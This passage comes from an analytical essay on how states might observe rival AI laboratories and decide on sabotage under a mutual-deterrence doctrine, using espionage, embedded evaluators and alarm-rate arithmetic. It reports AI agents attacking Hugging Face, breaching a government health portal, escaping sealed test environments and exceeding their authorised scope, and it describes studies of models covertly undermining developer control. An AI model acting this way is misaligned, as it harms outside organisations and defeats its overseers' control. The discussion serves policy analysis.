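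On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Without that report, a foreign analyst would have seen only that no new model appeared in October. That could mean a laboratory was in technical difficulty, holding back a model for safety reasons or starting a secret recursion.

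These cases do not show how far laboratories' internal models are usually ahead of public ones. To measure the lag, outsiders would need to know when a laboratory began using each model internally, and publishing that date is mostly up to the developers. Even a short lag matters when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, and a laboratory always used its models internally for four months before releasing them, the best public model would handle tasks only half as long as the laboratory's best model could.

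Companies sometimes publish figures that would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's release in November of data on its models' perplexity (how badly they predict text) over time. A rival could use such data to track the pace of progress if the company included its unreleased models and kept publishing.

The public version of a released model may also be a poor guide to what the developer's own staff can do with it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR still did not consider its time-horizon figures for the model robust, and a foreign agency with an ordinary subscription would have had less access than METR did.

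### What developers find out late

A spy in a laboratory can report only what somebody there knows or has recorded. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. During that week, a well-placed source on OpenAI's staff might have sincerely told a foreign government that the company was not involved.

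Another incident took longer to come to light. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the tests dated back to April. The company may have spent some of that time investigating, so the dates do not show how long it was unaware of the breaches.

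ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, foreign governments probably knew about only a small part of what had gone wrong.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to reconstruct events even with OpenAI's permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings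 were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An intelligence agency that stole the same logs could have dozens of analysts study them for months, if it had that long, but they could not ask OpenAI's engineers what the logs meant.

These delays also limit what one government can reliably tell another. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would both need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could notify each other. Such rules would not have helped in the week before OpenAI identified its own agents. During that week, an American official could have sincerely but wrongly assured Beijing that no American company was responsible.

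### Human sources

Agencies will still want people inside the laboratories. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan recruited and handled foreign agents as a CIA case officer and now works at RAND. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published his article in March. He mainly gives advice and makes few claims about current operations, so the article is not evidence of whether the United States has a source in any Chinese laboratory.

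Mulligan thinks human sources can supply information that technical collection cannot. His examples include data on computers with no network connection, leaders' intentions, and any "off-switches" that developers have hidden from their own AI. A state considering intervention would probably need human sources most for learning a project's purpose and who controls it.

Mulligan also sees an unusual opening for recruitment. Intelligence services traditionally recruit through money, ideology, compromise (blackmail, for example) and ego. Many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, and some care more about its dangers than about which country wins. Mulligan would tell them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed with care. A Chinese case officer could presumably make the same argument for China to a worried researcher in San Francisco.

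Even after recruiting a source, case officers may not recognise valuable information about AI, because it is technical and full of unfamiliar jargon. Headquarters can send them questions, but only about things it already knows to ask about. Mulligan therefore wants every case officer to have basic training in AI, with specialists at headquarters to help with reports that need more expertise.

The source may also be lying. An agent who has lost his access but wants to keep his income can give a language model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his organisation and his own past reports, and have it write plausible new reports. If he runs the model on his own computer, no outside company sees his prompts. Fabricators once needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing photographs and documents, but they can now generate these themselves.

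Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival laboratory has begun a recursion. It believes its source would report a recursion 80% of the time if there were one, and 10% of the time if there were not. A report should then raise the agency's estimate to 47%. If easier fabrication raised the rate of false reports to 30%, the same report would raise the estimate only to 23%.

Agencies can check their sources, but the tests are imperfect. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects much lower accuracy in the field. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Comparing a source's account with other evidence is probably a better test, since a fabricator would have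 to match satellite images, purchase records and intercepts he has not seen.

Human sources are also slow, and Mulligan expects AI to make meeting them more dangerous. Security services can already use AI to search stored camera footage for patterns in an intelligence officer's movements. He expects officers to keep relying on old techniques such as the dead drop, in which one person hides material for another to collect later. During a recursion, a report that waits even a week to be collected could be badly out of date.

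Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources will be less useful overall if fewer people have access to important information, which could happen in a laboratory that has automated most of its research.

### Hacking and whistleblowers

Hackers can be much quicker. An agency that has broken into a company's messaging system can read conversations as they happen, including complaints, test results and arguments about what to do next. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of OpenAI's outside evaluators has access to the company's internal Slack. A foreign hacker with a working exploit might therefore read discussions that OpenAI withholds from evaluators it has approved.

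An intelligence agency that exploits a flaw in Slack to read a company's messages will not see the most sensitive test results if engineers keep them on an isolated network. The company may also repair the flaw, and the agency could lose its view of the project just as the project becomes dangerous.

A government could try to mislead eavesdroppers as well. Mulligan imagines a country that uses AI to create ten fake telephone calls for every genuine one of intelligence value. An agency that intercepted them all might end up worse informed than if it had intercepted none. A human source could help by confirming which calls took place, even without knowing what the speakers said. This deception would be harder inside a working laboratory, because its staff rely on the same messages to do their jobs. Planting a few false documents where employees rarely look might be more practical.

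A whistleblower can reveal that a secret project exists, which an outsider may not have suspected, and can explain what the documents mean. But an agency cannot choose when a whistleblower comes forward, and an insider who approaches a foreign government unprompted is hard to judge. Mulligan writes that many of the most valuable agents began this way, yet most people who volunteer are fabricators, plants or otherwise unhelpful.

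Scher suggests encouraging whistleblowers with rewards and protection. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. His proposal is meant for an international agreement that makes the secret research illegal. Under MAIM alone, the research might be lawful and the reward would come from a hostile government, so the whistleblower's own country would probably treat the disclosure as spying.

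### Whether espionage undermines deterrence

In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that espionage could damage the deterrence regime that depends on it. A spy who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal its work, so each state has a strong reason to tighten secrecy and hunt for spies. A state may also spread false information, perhaps with help from advanced AI, to make its progress look slower than it is. The better these efforts work, the less its rival can learn about the project. If the rival discovers the deception, it may conclude that the project is even more advanced than it feared.

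Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be relatively easy and list this among the reasons mutual sabotage is the default. Their escalation ladder places the theft of model weights one rung above espionage, with covert sabotage. The distinction makes sense in principle, since a state that steals the weights gets the model itself rather than just the warning it would get from learning a rival's test scores.

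Spying to observe a rival's AI development is hard to separate from spying to steal or sabotage it. The surest way for an intelligence agency to find out what an unreleased model can do is to run it, which requires either a copy of the model or secret access to the laboratory's computers. The agency could settle for test results and internal plans, which would be less useful to its own country's developers. But the laboratory might discover the intrusion without learning what the intruder took or meant to do next, so it would have to consider the possibility of theft or sabotage even if the other state only wanted to observe.

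Arnold agrees that security at American laboratories is poor, calling it "shockingly lax". He disputes the MAIM proposal less on how easy spying is now than on whether it would stay easy. Some laboratories had begun to tighten security before anyone proposed MAIM. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic had said in October 2024 that it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, and had since built an in-house security team. In spring 2025 the company also promised stronger security before deploying a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Under a rule like that, a laboratory becomes harder to spy on at about the stage when a rival most needs to know what it is doing.

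A credible threat of sabotage would give laboratories another reason for secrecy. They could divide projects into compartments, keep the most important work off ordinary messaging systems and let fewer people know the overall plan. These measures would slow the work, so a laboratory might not adopt them fully. An intelligence agency might also keep a source it already had inside. But the ability to spy on most companies with a zero-day flaw in 2025 is weak evidence that a state could continuously watch a guarded project a few years later.

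Arnold's argument is weaker if it means that states would tolerate no spying at all. He acknowledges that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some leeway to spy, even though botched missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation. Rivals might reach a similar understanding about AI if both preferred being watched to being attacked by mistake. It would be hardest to maintain for access to model weights, because one theft could give away years of work.

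False information can also make a project look larger than it is, because companies want to impress investors. An intelligence agency could receive low figures from a ministry and high ones from a company the ministry supervises, and mistake either for the truth.

### What embedded evaluators could tell a rival

Outside evaluators could provide some information without espionage. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic started in October with six people from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a programme with four organisations and narrower terms than Anthropic's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangements, and Mowshowitz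 quotes many of OpenAI's terms.

| Evaluator | Laboratory | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; needs OpenAI's agreement to interview staff |
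| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; monitoring of models | Access to one selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators can see things that a satellite or a tester of public models cannot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether models used inside OpenAI have tried to do so. An analyst in Beijing who read the resulting reports might learn a good deal about whether OpenAI controlled its systems, which could make it easier to tell an accident from an attack.

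The reports would be less useful for judging how close a laboratory was to superintelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share with the public. Evaluators may see some of it, but readers will mainly get the evaluators' conclusions and selected evidence. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Invited evaluators therefore face the same problem that Arnold describes for spies.

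The evaluators may eventually pay more attention to progress. In August METR said that about $71 million in new funding commitments would support several projects, including tracking recursive self-improvement. It has also had access to more evidence than it could publish. For a 2025 review, it received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. A team with similar evidence could say whether AI was doing most of a laboratory's research, but a foreign government would have to trust the team's judgement.

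Beijing might not trust outside evaluations of American laboratories. The laboratories choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them, Accenture, with which it also runs a joint business group. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its June evaluation. The newer terms are stronger in some respects. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something that an employee told Apollo. These disclosures would show a foreign reader where information was missing, but not what it was.

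Employees may find it hard to pass warnings to the evaluators. Under Apollo Research's terms, if a person not approved by OpenAI approaches the team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That may be enough for routine questions, but someone who wanted to expose a secret project would probably avoid a process that began by telling the company.

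Timing is another limit. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a single six-week visit. If a recursion takes only months, much of it could happen between an evaluator's last day on site and the publication of its findings. All these arrangements also concern American companies, so China would learn more about American laboratories from them, while the United States would learn nothing about Chinese ones.

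Spies could also target the evaluators, since a small nonprofit might be easier to penetrate than the laboratory it is studying. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later systematically probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Laboratories can reduce the risk by keeping the evaluators' work on company computers, as Anthropic does.

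A laboratory could end these voluntary arrangements when it had something to hide. If it suddenly made evaluators leave who had been publishing regularly, a rival government would have reason to ask why, but could not tell from their departure alone whether the laboratory was hiding a dangerous project or had fallen out with them over trade secrets.

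## Missed advances, false alarms and the time left to decide

When evaluators suddenly leave a rival's laboratory, or a new data centre appears in satellite images, an intelligence agency has to decide whether the evidence justifies an alarm. Two rates describe how well it decides. The hit rate is the probability that the agency raises an alarm when a dangerous project exists, so an agency with an 80% hit rate misses one such project in five. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when none exists.

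No one has published measurements of either rate for AI projects, so the following example uses invented numbers to show how the two errors are related. The numbers are not estimates of how common either error is.

### How one error trades against the other

Suppose an agency reviews its evidence about a rival every three months and scores how suspicious the rival looks. Dangerous projects tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because an ordinary cloud company may also order many chips and guard its laboratories closely. The agency raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it catches more dangerous projects but also raises more false alarms.

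Before each review, the agency thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has a dangerous project. In 1,000 such reviews, the rival would have a dangerous project in 50 of them and not in the other 950. If the agency detects 80% of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases without one, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%.

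| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a real project after an alarm | Chance of a real project without an alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bar | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% | 59% |
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% | 34% |
| Higher bar | 42% | 1% | 69% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Better evidence | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% | 4% |

The first three rows use evidence of the same quality and differ only in the bar for raising an alarm. The calculation assumes that the scores for dangerous and harmless projects follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the bar until false alarms fall to 1% makes an alarm much more credible, but the agency then misses more than half of the dangerous projects. To reduce false alarms to 1% and still catch 80% of dangerous projects, it needs evidence that better separates dangerous projects from harmless ones, perhaps from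 a source inside the laboratory. An alarm would then be right 81% of the time.

The last column assumes four independent reviews in a year when the rival has no dangerous project. If two states watched each other at the starting rates, there would be a 57% chance that at least one raised a false alarm during the year. In practice, successive reviews may share a mistaken assumption, as American assessments of Iraq's weapons did before the 2003 war. There would then be fewer separate false alarms, but each would be more likely to survive the next review.

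The meaning of an alarm also depends on what the agency believed beforehand. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear less convinced than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. An agency that started from a 1% chance rather than 5% would put the chance at only 7% after the same alarm. Two competent agencies could therefore give their governments very different advice from the same evidence.

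### A rule for acting

Whether a 30% chance is enough to justify sabotage depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_false be the cost of attacking when there is no dangerous project, and C_miss the cost of failing to attack when there is one. If p is the probability that the project is real, attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Attacking is the less costly choice when

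p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the state should attack whenever the probability that a project is dangerous exceeds 10%. It would therefore act on the alarm in the example, although such alarms are wrong 70% of the time. Over the 1,000 situations, it would launch 95 needless attacks to stop 40 dangerous projects.

Wildeford and Delaney expect governments to be much more cautious. They think a state would need to be highly confident about the danger of superintelligence before it risked a war. Under the rule, a government that waited until it was 90% sure would be treating a mistaken attack as nine times as bad as a missed project. Much of the disagreement over whether states would use sabotage is therefore about how bad a mistaken attack would be compared with a missed project, and better intelligence would not resolve it.

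The rule also assumes that the attack works. Suppose a state would lose 10 units if its rival succeeded and 1 unit to retaliation if it attacked. Against a rival that would otherwise succeed, an attack that was certain to work would reduce the state's loss from 10 units to 1, which gives the 10% bar. An attack with an even chance of working would reduce the expected loss only to 6 units, and the bar would rise to 20%. With a one-in-three chance, the bar would be 30%, about the probability that follows an alarm. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, which is therefore also a reason for a government to demand stronger evidence.

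### When the stakes outweigh the evidence

At the starting rates in the example, an alarm raises the probability of a dangerous project to 30%, and a review without an alarm lowers it to 1.2%. The agency's findings affect the decision to attack only if the government thinks a miss is between about 2.4 and about 85 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the government would not attack even after an alarm, and above it, the government would attack even without one, because a 1.2% chance would still be too high.

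Belief in existential stakes can push a government beyond the upper ratio. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a fearful superpower that may decide that retaliation and escalation would be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival. If its leaders set no limit on the losses they would accept to avoid domination, their threshold for acting falls towards zero and no realistic amount of evidence could reassure them. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to a similar belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

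However, a war between nuclear powers could also destroy the state that started it over a false alarm. If its leaders considered that as bad as domination, an attack would be justified only if the alarm had at least a 50% chance of being real, and the alarm in the example would not meet that threshold. Delaney gives several other reasons why a missed advance might do less harm than MAIM's premise implies. China might expect to catch up quickly or to steal the leading model even late in an intelligence explosion, and nuclear weapons might still deter a state that had superintelligence. A government that believed any of these would have less reason to act on weak evidence.

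Raising the agency's hit rate would reassure a frightened government more than lowering its false-alarm rate. Suppose the agency caught 98% of dangerous projects and still raised false alarms 10% of the time. If a review raised no alarm, the chance that the project was dangerous would be only about 0.1%, and a government would attack only if it considered a miss more than 855 times as bad as an unnecessary attack. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% while leaving the hit rate at 80% would raise that ratio only from about 85 to 94. To prevent a panicked attack, the agency therefore has to be thorough enough that governments are reassured when it raises no alarm, which is difficult if it misses small sites and unreleased models.

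There is little sign that either government is near that point. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr writes that American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts don't think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and they consider the wide use of AI at least as important as having the strongest model. He accepts that this could change if one clear threshold emerged on the way to superintelligence. MIRI observes that uncertainty could make leaders more cautious, or lead them to assume the worst and act early.

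### Pressure to strike first

Fear of a rival's mistakes can give a state a reason to attack. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each state thinks its rival will attack if the rival suspects superintelligence is close, and so concludes that it had better attack first. In the example, the rival of a state with no dangerous project would have a 34% chance each year of a false alarm about that state. If the state knew that its rival attacked on every alarm, it would have a motive to strike first, even if it believed the rival had no dangerous project either.

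Arnold does not explain what the first strike would achieve. In a nuclear war, a first strike might destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. Under MAIM, the projects are data centres and laboratories, which states would sabotage with hackers, agents and missiles. A state that wrecked its rival's data centres would still be vulnerable to the rival's missiles, and would have given the rival a reason to use them. It might strike anyway so that both projects suffered and neither side gained a lead. It could also attack the rival's cyber units, but that would be closer to starting a war than to sabotaging a project.

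Mazarr notes that a state could also get ahead of an attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival acts. It may then be able to block the attack altogether. A developer that expected sabotage would therefore want to hurry through the most dangerous stage, and its rival, knowing this, would have less time to check its evidence. This form of the spiral seems more plausible than an exchange of first strikes, because hurrying does not require a government to start a conflict.

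The fullest early warning about mistaken attacks came from RAND, days after the MAIM paper appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each state would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw, which they feared would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr quotes this passage in his later essay and adds that he finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

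Hendrycks and Khoja reply that premature attacks, like poor visibility, are a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

They are probably right about the source of the danger. A government that feared losing everything would face the same two errors if nobody had ever written about MAIM. But a doctrine can change the losses and probabilities in the rule. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, so that a state could easily justify it at home and abroad. A state would then lose less by attacking, even mistakenly, and so would attack on weaker evidence. The inspections that MAIM's proponents hope for would improve the evidence and make mistakes rarer. If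 states adopted the threats years before they agreed on inspection, MAIM could make mistaken attacks more likely in the meantime.

Mazarr would rather limit the harm from misjudging a rival. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies able to withstand a rival's advance. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one state complete control. If he is right, missing one step would do far less harm, and an attack would be much harder to justify.

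But his plan still depends on observation, and parts of it conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, but also to hide and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure to protect them from attack. If China did the same, each government would have more sites to find, and they would be harder to observe. Both could feel safer from sabotage while knowing less about what the other was building.

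### How much time a state needs

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. To stop a recursion, a state has to detect it, analyse the evidence, decide what to do and wait for its action to take effect:

detection + analysis + decision + effect < the time the rival still needs

Suppose analysis takes two weeks, the decision one week and the sabotage two. The agency must then detect the recursion at least five weeks before the rival finishes. Suppose also that the agency holds a review every three months, that each review has an 80% chance of detecting the recursion, and that the recursion begins at a random moment between reviews. If the recursion takes six months, the agency has about a 90% chance of detecting it in time, because there may be a second review if the first misses it. If the recursion takes nine weeks, the chance falls to 25%. If it takes less than five weeks, the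 state cannot respond in time even if the agency detects it on the first day.

The agency could hold a review every week, but each review would add another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 10% per review and errors were independent, the agency would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm a year. Even at 1% per review, the chance would be 41%. More frequent reviews therefore need to be more accurate, though a week will usually produce less new evidence than three months.

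Governments could save time at the decision stage. Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should prepare contingency plans, so that leaders have good options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Arnold mentions the more worrying possibility that an alarm might trigger sabotage plans automatically. That would save perhaps a week, but it would remove the chance for someone to catch a false alarm, such as a cloud service mistaken for a secret project.

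### The dispute over speed

Estimates of how long a recursion would take vary so widely that they lead to opposite conclusions about deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis holds that a recursion could take days to weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. MIRI gives no figure in the main text of its essay and reports only that others find it plausible that a recursion could outpace any response. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an even faster scenario in which takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

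Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. At the lower end of that range, the agency in the example would not have plenty of time. Their fallback is to use inspection to support earlier red lines, but states would have to build the inspection system before they know how fast a recursion would be.

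Delaney also expects a takeoff to last months to years, but he points out that MAIM depends on how fast AI improves. A rival would be caught off guard if progress were too quick, and would have no reason to attack if it were so slow that the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. An algorithmic breakthrough could still cause a sudden jump, though Delaney would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

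No one has observed a recursion, so none of these arguments rests on one. Researchers can at least ask whether the feedback that would drive a recursion is already strong enough to speed itself up.

### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration. As in Tadepalli's software intelligence explosion, progress would keep speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Automating all AI research would not be enough to guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find, or research might have to wait for experiments. In their simplified model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

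- The return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The paper puts this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of AI capability on research, or how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, adds to research effort.
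- The effect of algorithms on capability. The paper puts this at about 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point adds at least 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

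Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure has been about a 9% gain in engineers' productivity per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% a point.

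This is some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but the return may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If AI had given no help over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last 8, the recent return would have been about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They also warn that there is almost no direct evidence about the return, the quantity that most affects the result.

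Other evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But more capable AI researchers may need more chips for their experiments, and the easiest improvements may soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration may come first in narrow tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An agency that relied on tests of those skills could raise an alarm about a system that was still weak at most other work.

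An outside observer would need figures that laboratories do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research, and little on how much AI contributes to new technical advances. Even with all the figures, their condition would only show whether progress was accelerating by itself, not how many weeks or years remained before superintelligence. It therefore cannot show whether the fast or slow view of a recursion is correct.

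### Why a recursion may not look fast

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closer to the question of speed. His model follows what happens to a small improvement in an AI system's research ability as it passes from one generation of systems to the next. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much the improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. The effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is greater than 1 and fades if R is less than 1.

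Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 0.75. If the laboratory found a better way of checking and using its AI's ideas, so that 80% of the gain reached the next system, R would rise to 1.2. The laboratory would have crossed the threshold without building a more capable model, so a spy who stole its latest test scores would see no change.

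In Burtsev's model, improvements can begin to compound before anyone can see an acceleration, because growth is slow when R is just above 1. Progress can also be rapid when R is below 1, because a laboratory that buys more chips or hires more people will advance faster without strengthening the feedback. An agency that watches only the speed of progress can therefore miss the early stages of a recursion, and it can also raise a false alarm over a laboratory that has only spent more money.

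In the model, the effect of an improvement also can't grow faster than ln R / τ, however fast the research itself goes, where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as greater research productivity through a new system. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most once every six months. If a cycle takes a week, it could double weekly. A recursion lasting days or weeks would therefore need either very short development cycles or very strong feedback. An agency may learn the length of a cycle more easily than the strength of the feedback, for example from a source who knows how often the laboratory replaces the models its researchers use.

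Burtsev says an observer would have to estimate the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over successive cycles to tell a recursion from ordinary fast progress. Slow development would give the observer more time, but the evidence would also take longer to gather. Following just two six-month cycles would take a year. Weekly cycles would provide evidence quickly, but the rival would also be advancing quickly.

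In Burtsev's simple model, an agency that studied one laboratory at a time could misjudge progress in two other ways. If laboratories learn enough from one another, improvements can compound across the whole industry even when R is below 1 inside every company. Compounding can also end by itself as further progress becomes harder, so a state might attack a project that was about to slow down anyway. Burtsev chose the model's numbers for illustration, and nobody has yet measured R at a real laboratory.

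### What waiting gains and costs

A government that receives an alarm can attack at once or look for more evidence. Suppose it can order a second, independent check with the same 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate. If the second check also raises an alarm, the probability of a real project rises from 30% to 77%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9%, and a government that attacks only when the probability is above 10% would narrowly decide against attacking.

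Of the 135 alarms in the original example, 95 were false. The second check would dismiss about 85 of these, but also 8 of the 40 real projects. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the check is worth making, but only just. If a miss is more than about eleven times as harmful, the government would do better to attack without the check, even if the check took no time.

Checking takes time, and the rival may finish its project before the check is done. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, checking stops being worthwhile when a real project has more than about a 5% chance of getting out of reach in the meantime. How long a government can wait therefore depends on how fast it thinks a recursion would be. The table assumes that the project is equally likely to get out of reach at any moment up to the longest time shown.

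| Longest time the recursion might still take | Longest worthwhile wait for a second check |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 9 days |
| 2 years | 5 weeks |

An agency would have time to question a source and compare the answers with satellite images if a recursion could take two years, but the government would have to decide within a day if it might take two weeks. Disagreements about speed that seem academic could therefore lead governments to act very differently on the same alarm. A less fearful government could be far more patient. If it thought a miss was only 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the check would be worthwhile even with an 80% chance that a real project would get out of reach during the wait.

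A state could also try to gain time to check its evidence again with a limited attack, such as a covert cyberattack that delayed a rival's training run by a month. Because a mistaken cyberattack would do less harm than a mistaken missile strike, a government could justify one on weaker evidence and would probably make such mistakes more often. If the rival had no dangerous project and discovered the sabotage, it might wonder whether the saboteur was trying to protect its own lead, and raise an alarm in turn.

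## What past intelligence on weapons programmes got right and wrong

Governments have been trying to observe one another's secret weapons programmes for about eighty years, and declassified estimates, official inquiries and defectors' accounts show how some of those attempts turned out. The known cases are a biased sample, because historians can only study programmes that somebody eventually found or admitted to, and intelligence failures attract more inquiries than successes.

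### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 24 August 1949 the CIA circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and mid-1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the mistake through three years of estimates. In October 1946, with very little evidence, analysts had estimated 1950 to 1953. As they studied the question further, they leaned towards the later date, which made their estimates more precise but less accurate.

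Analysts estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb relied mainly on its supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little usable ore, and Western governments had bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts did not know that Soviet miners were already working poor but adequate deposits in the Urals. They also based their timetable on the American wartime project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and German experts and knew that a bomb would work.

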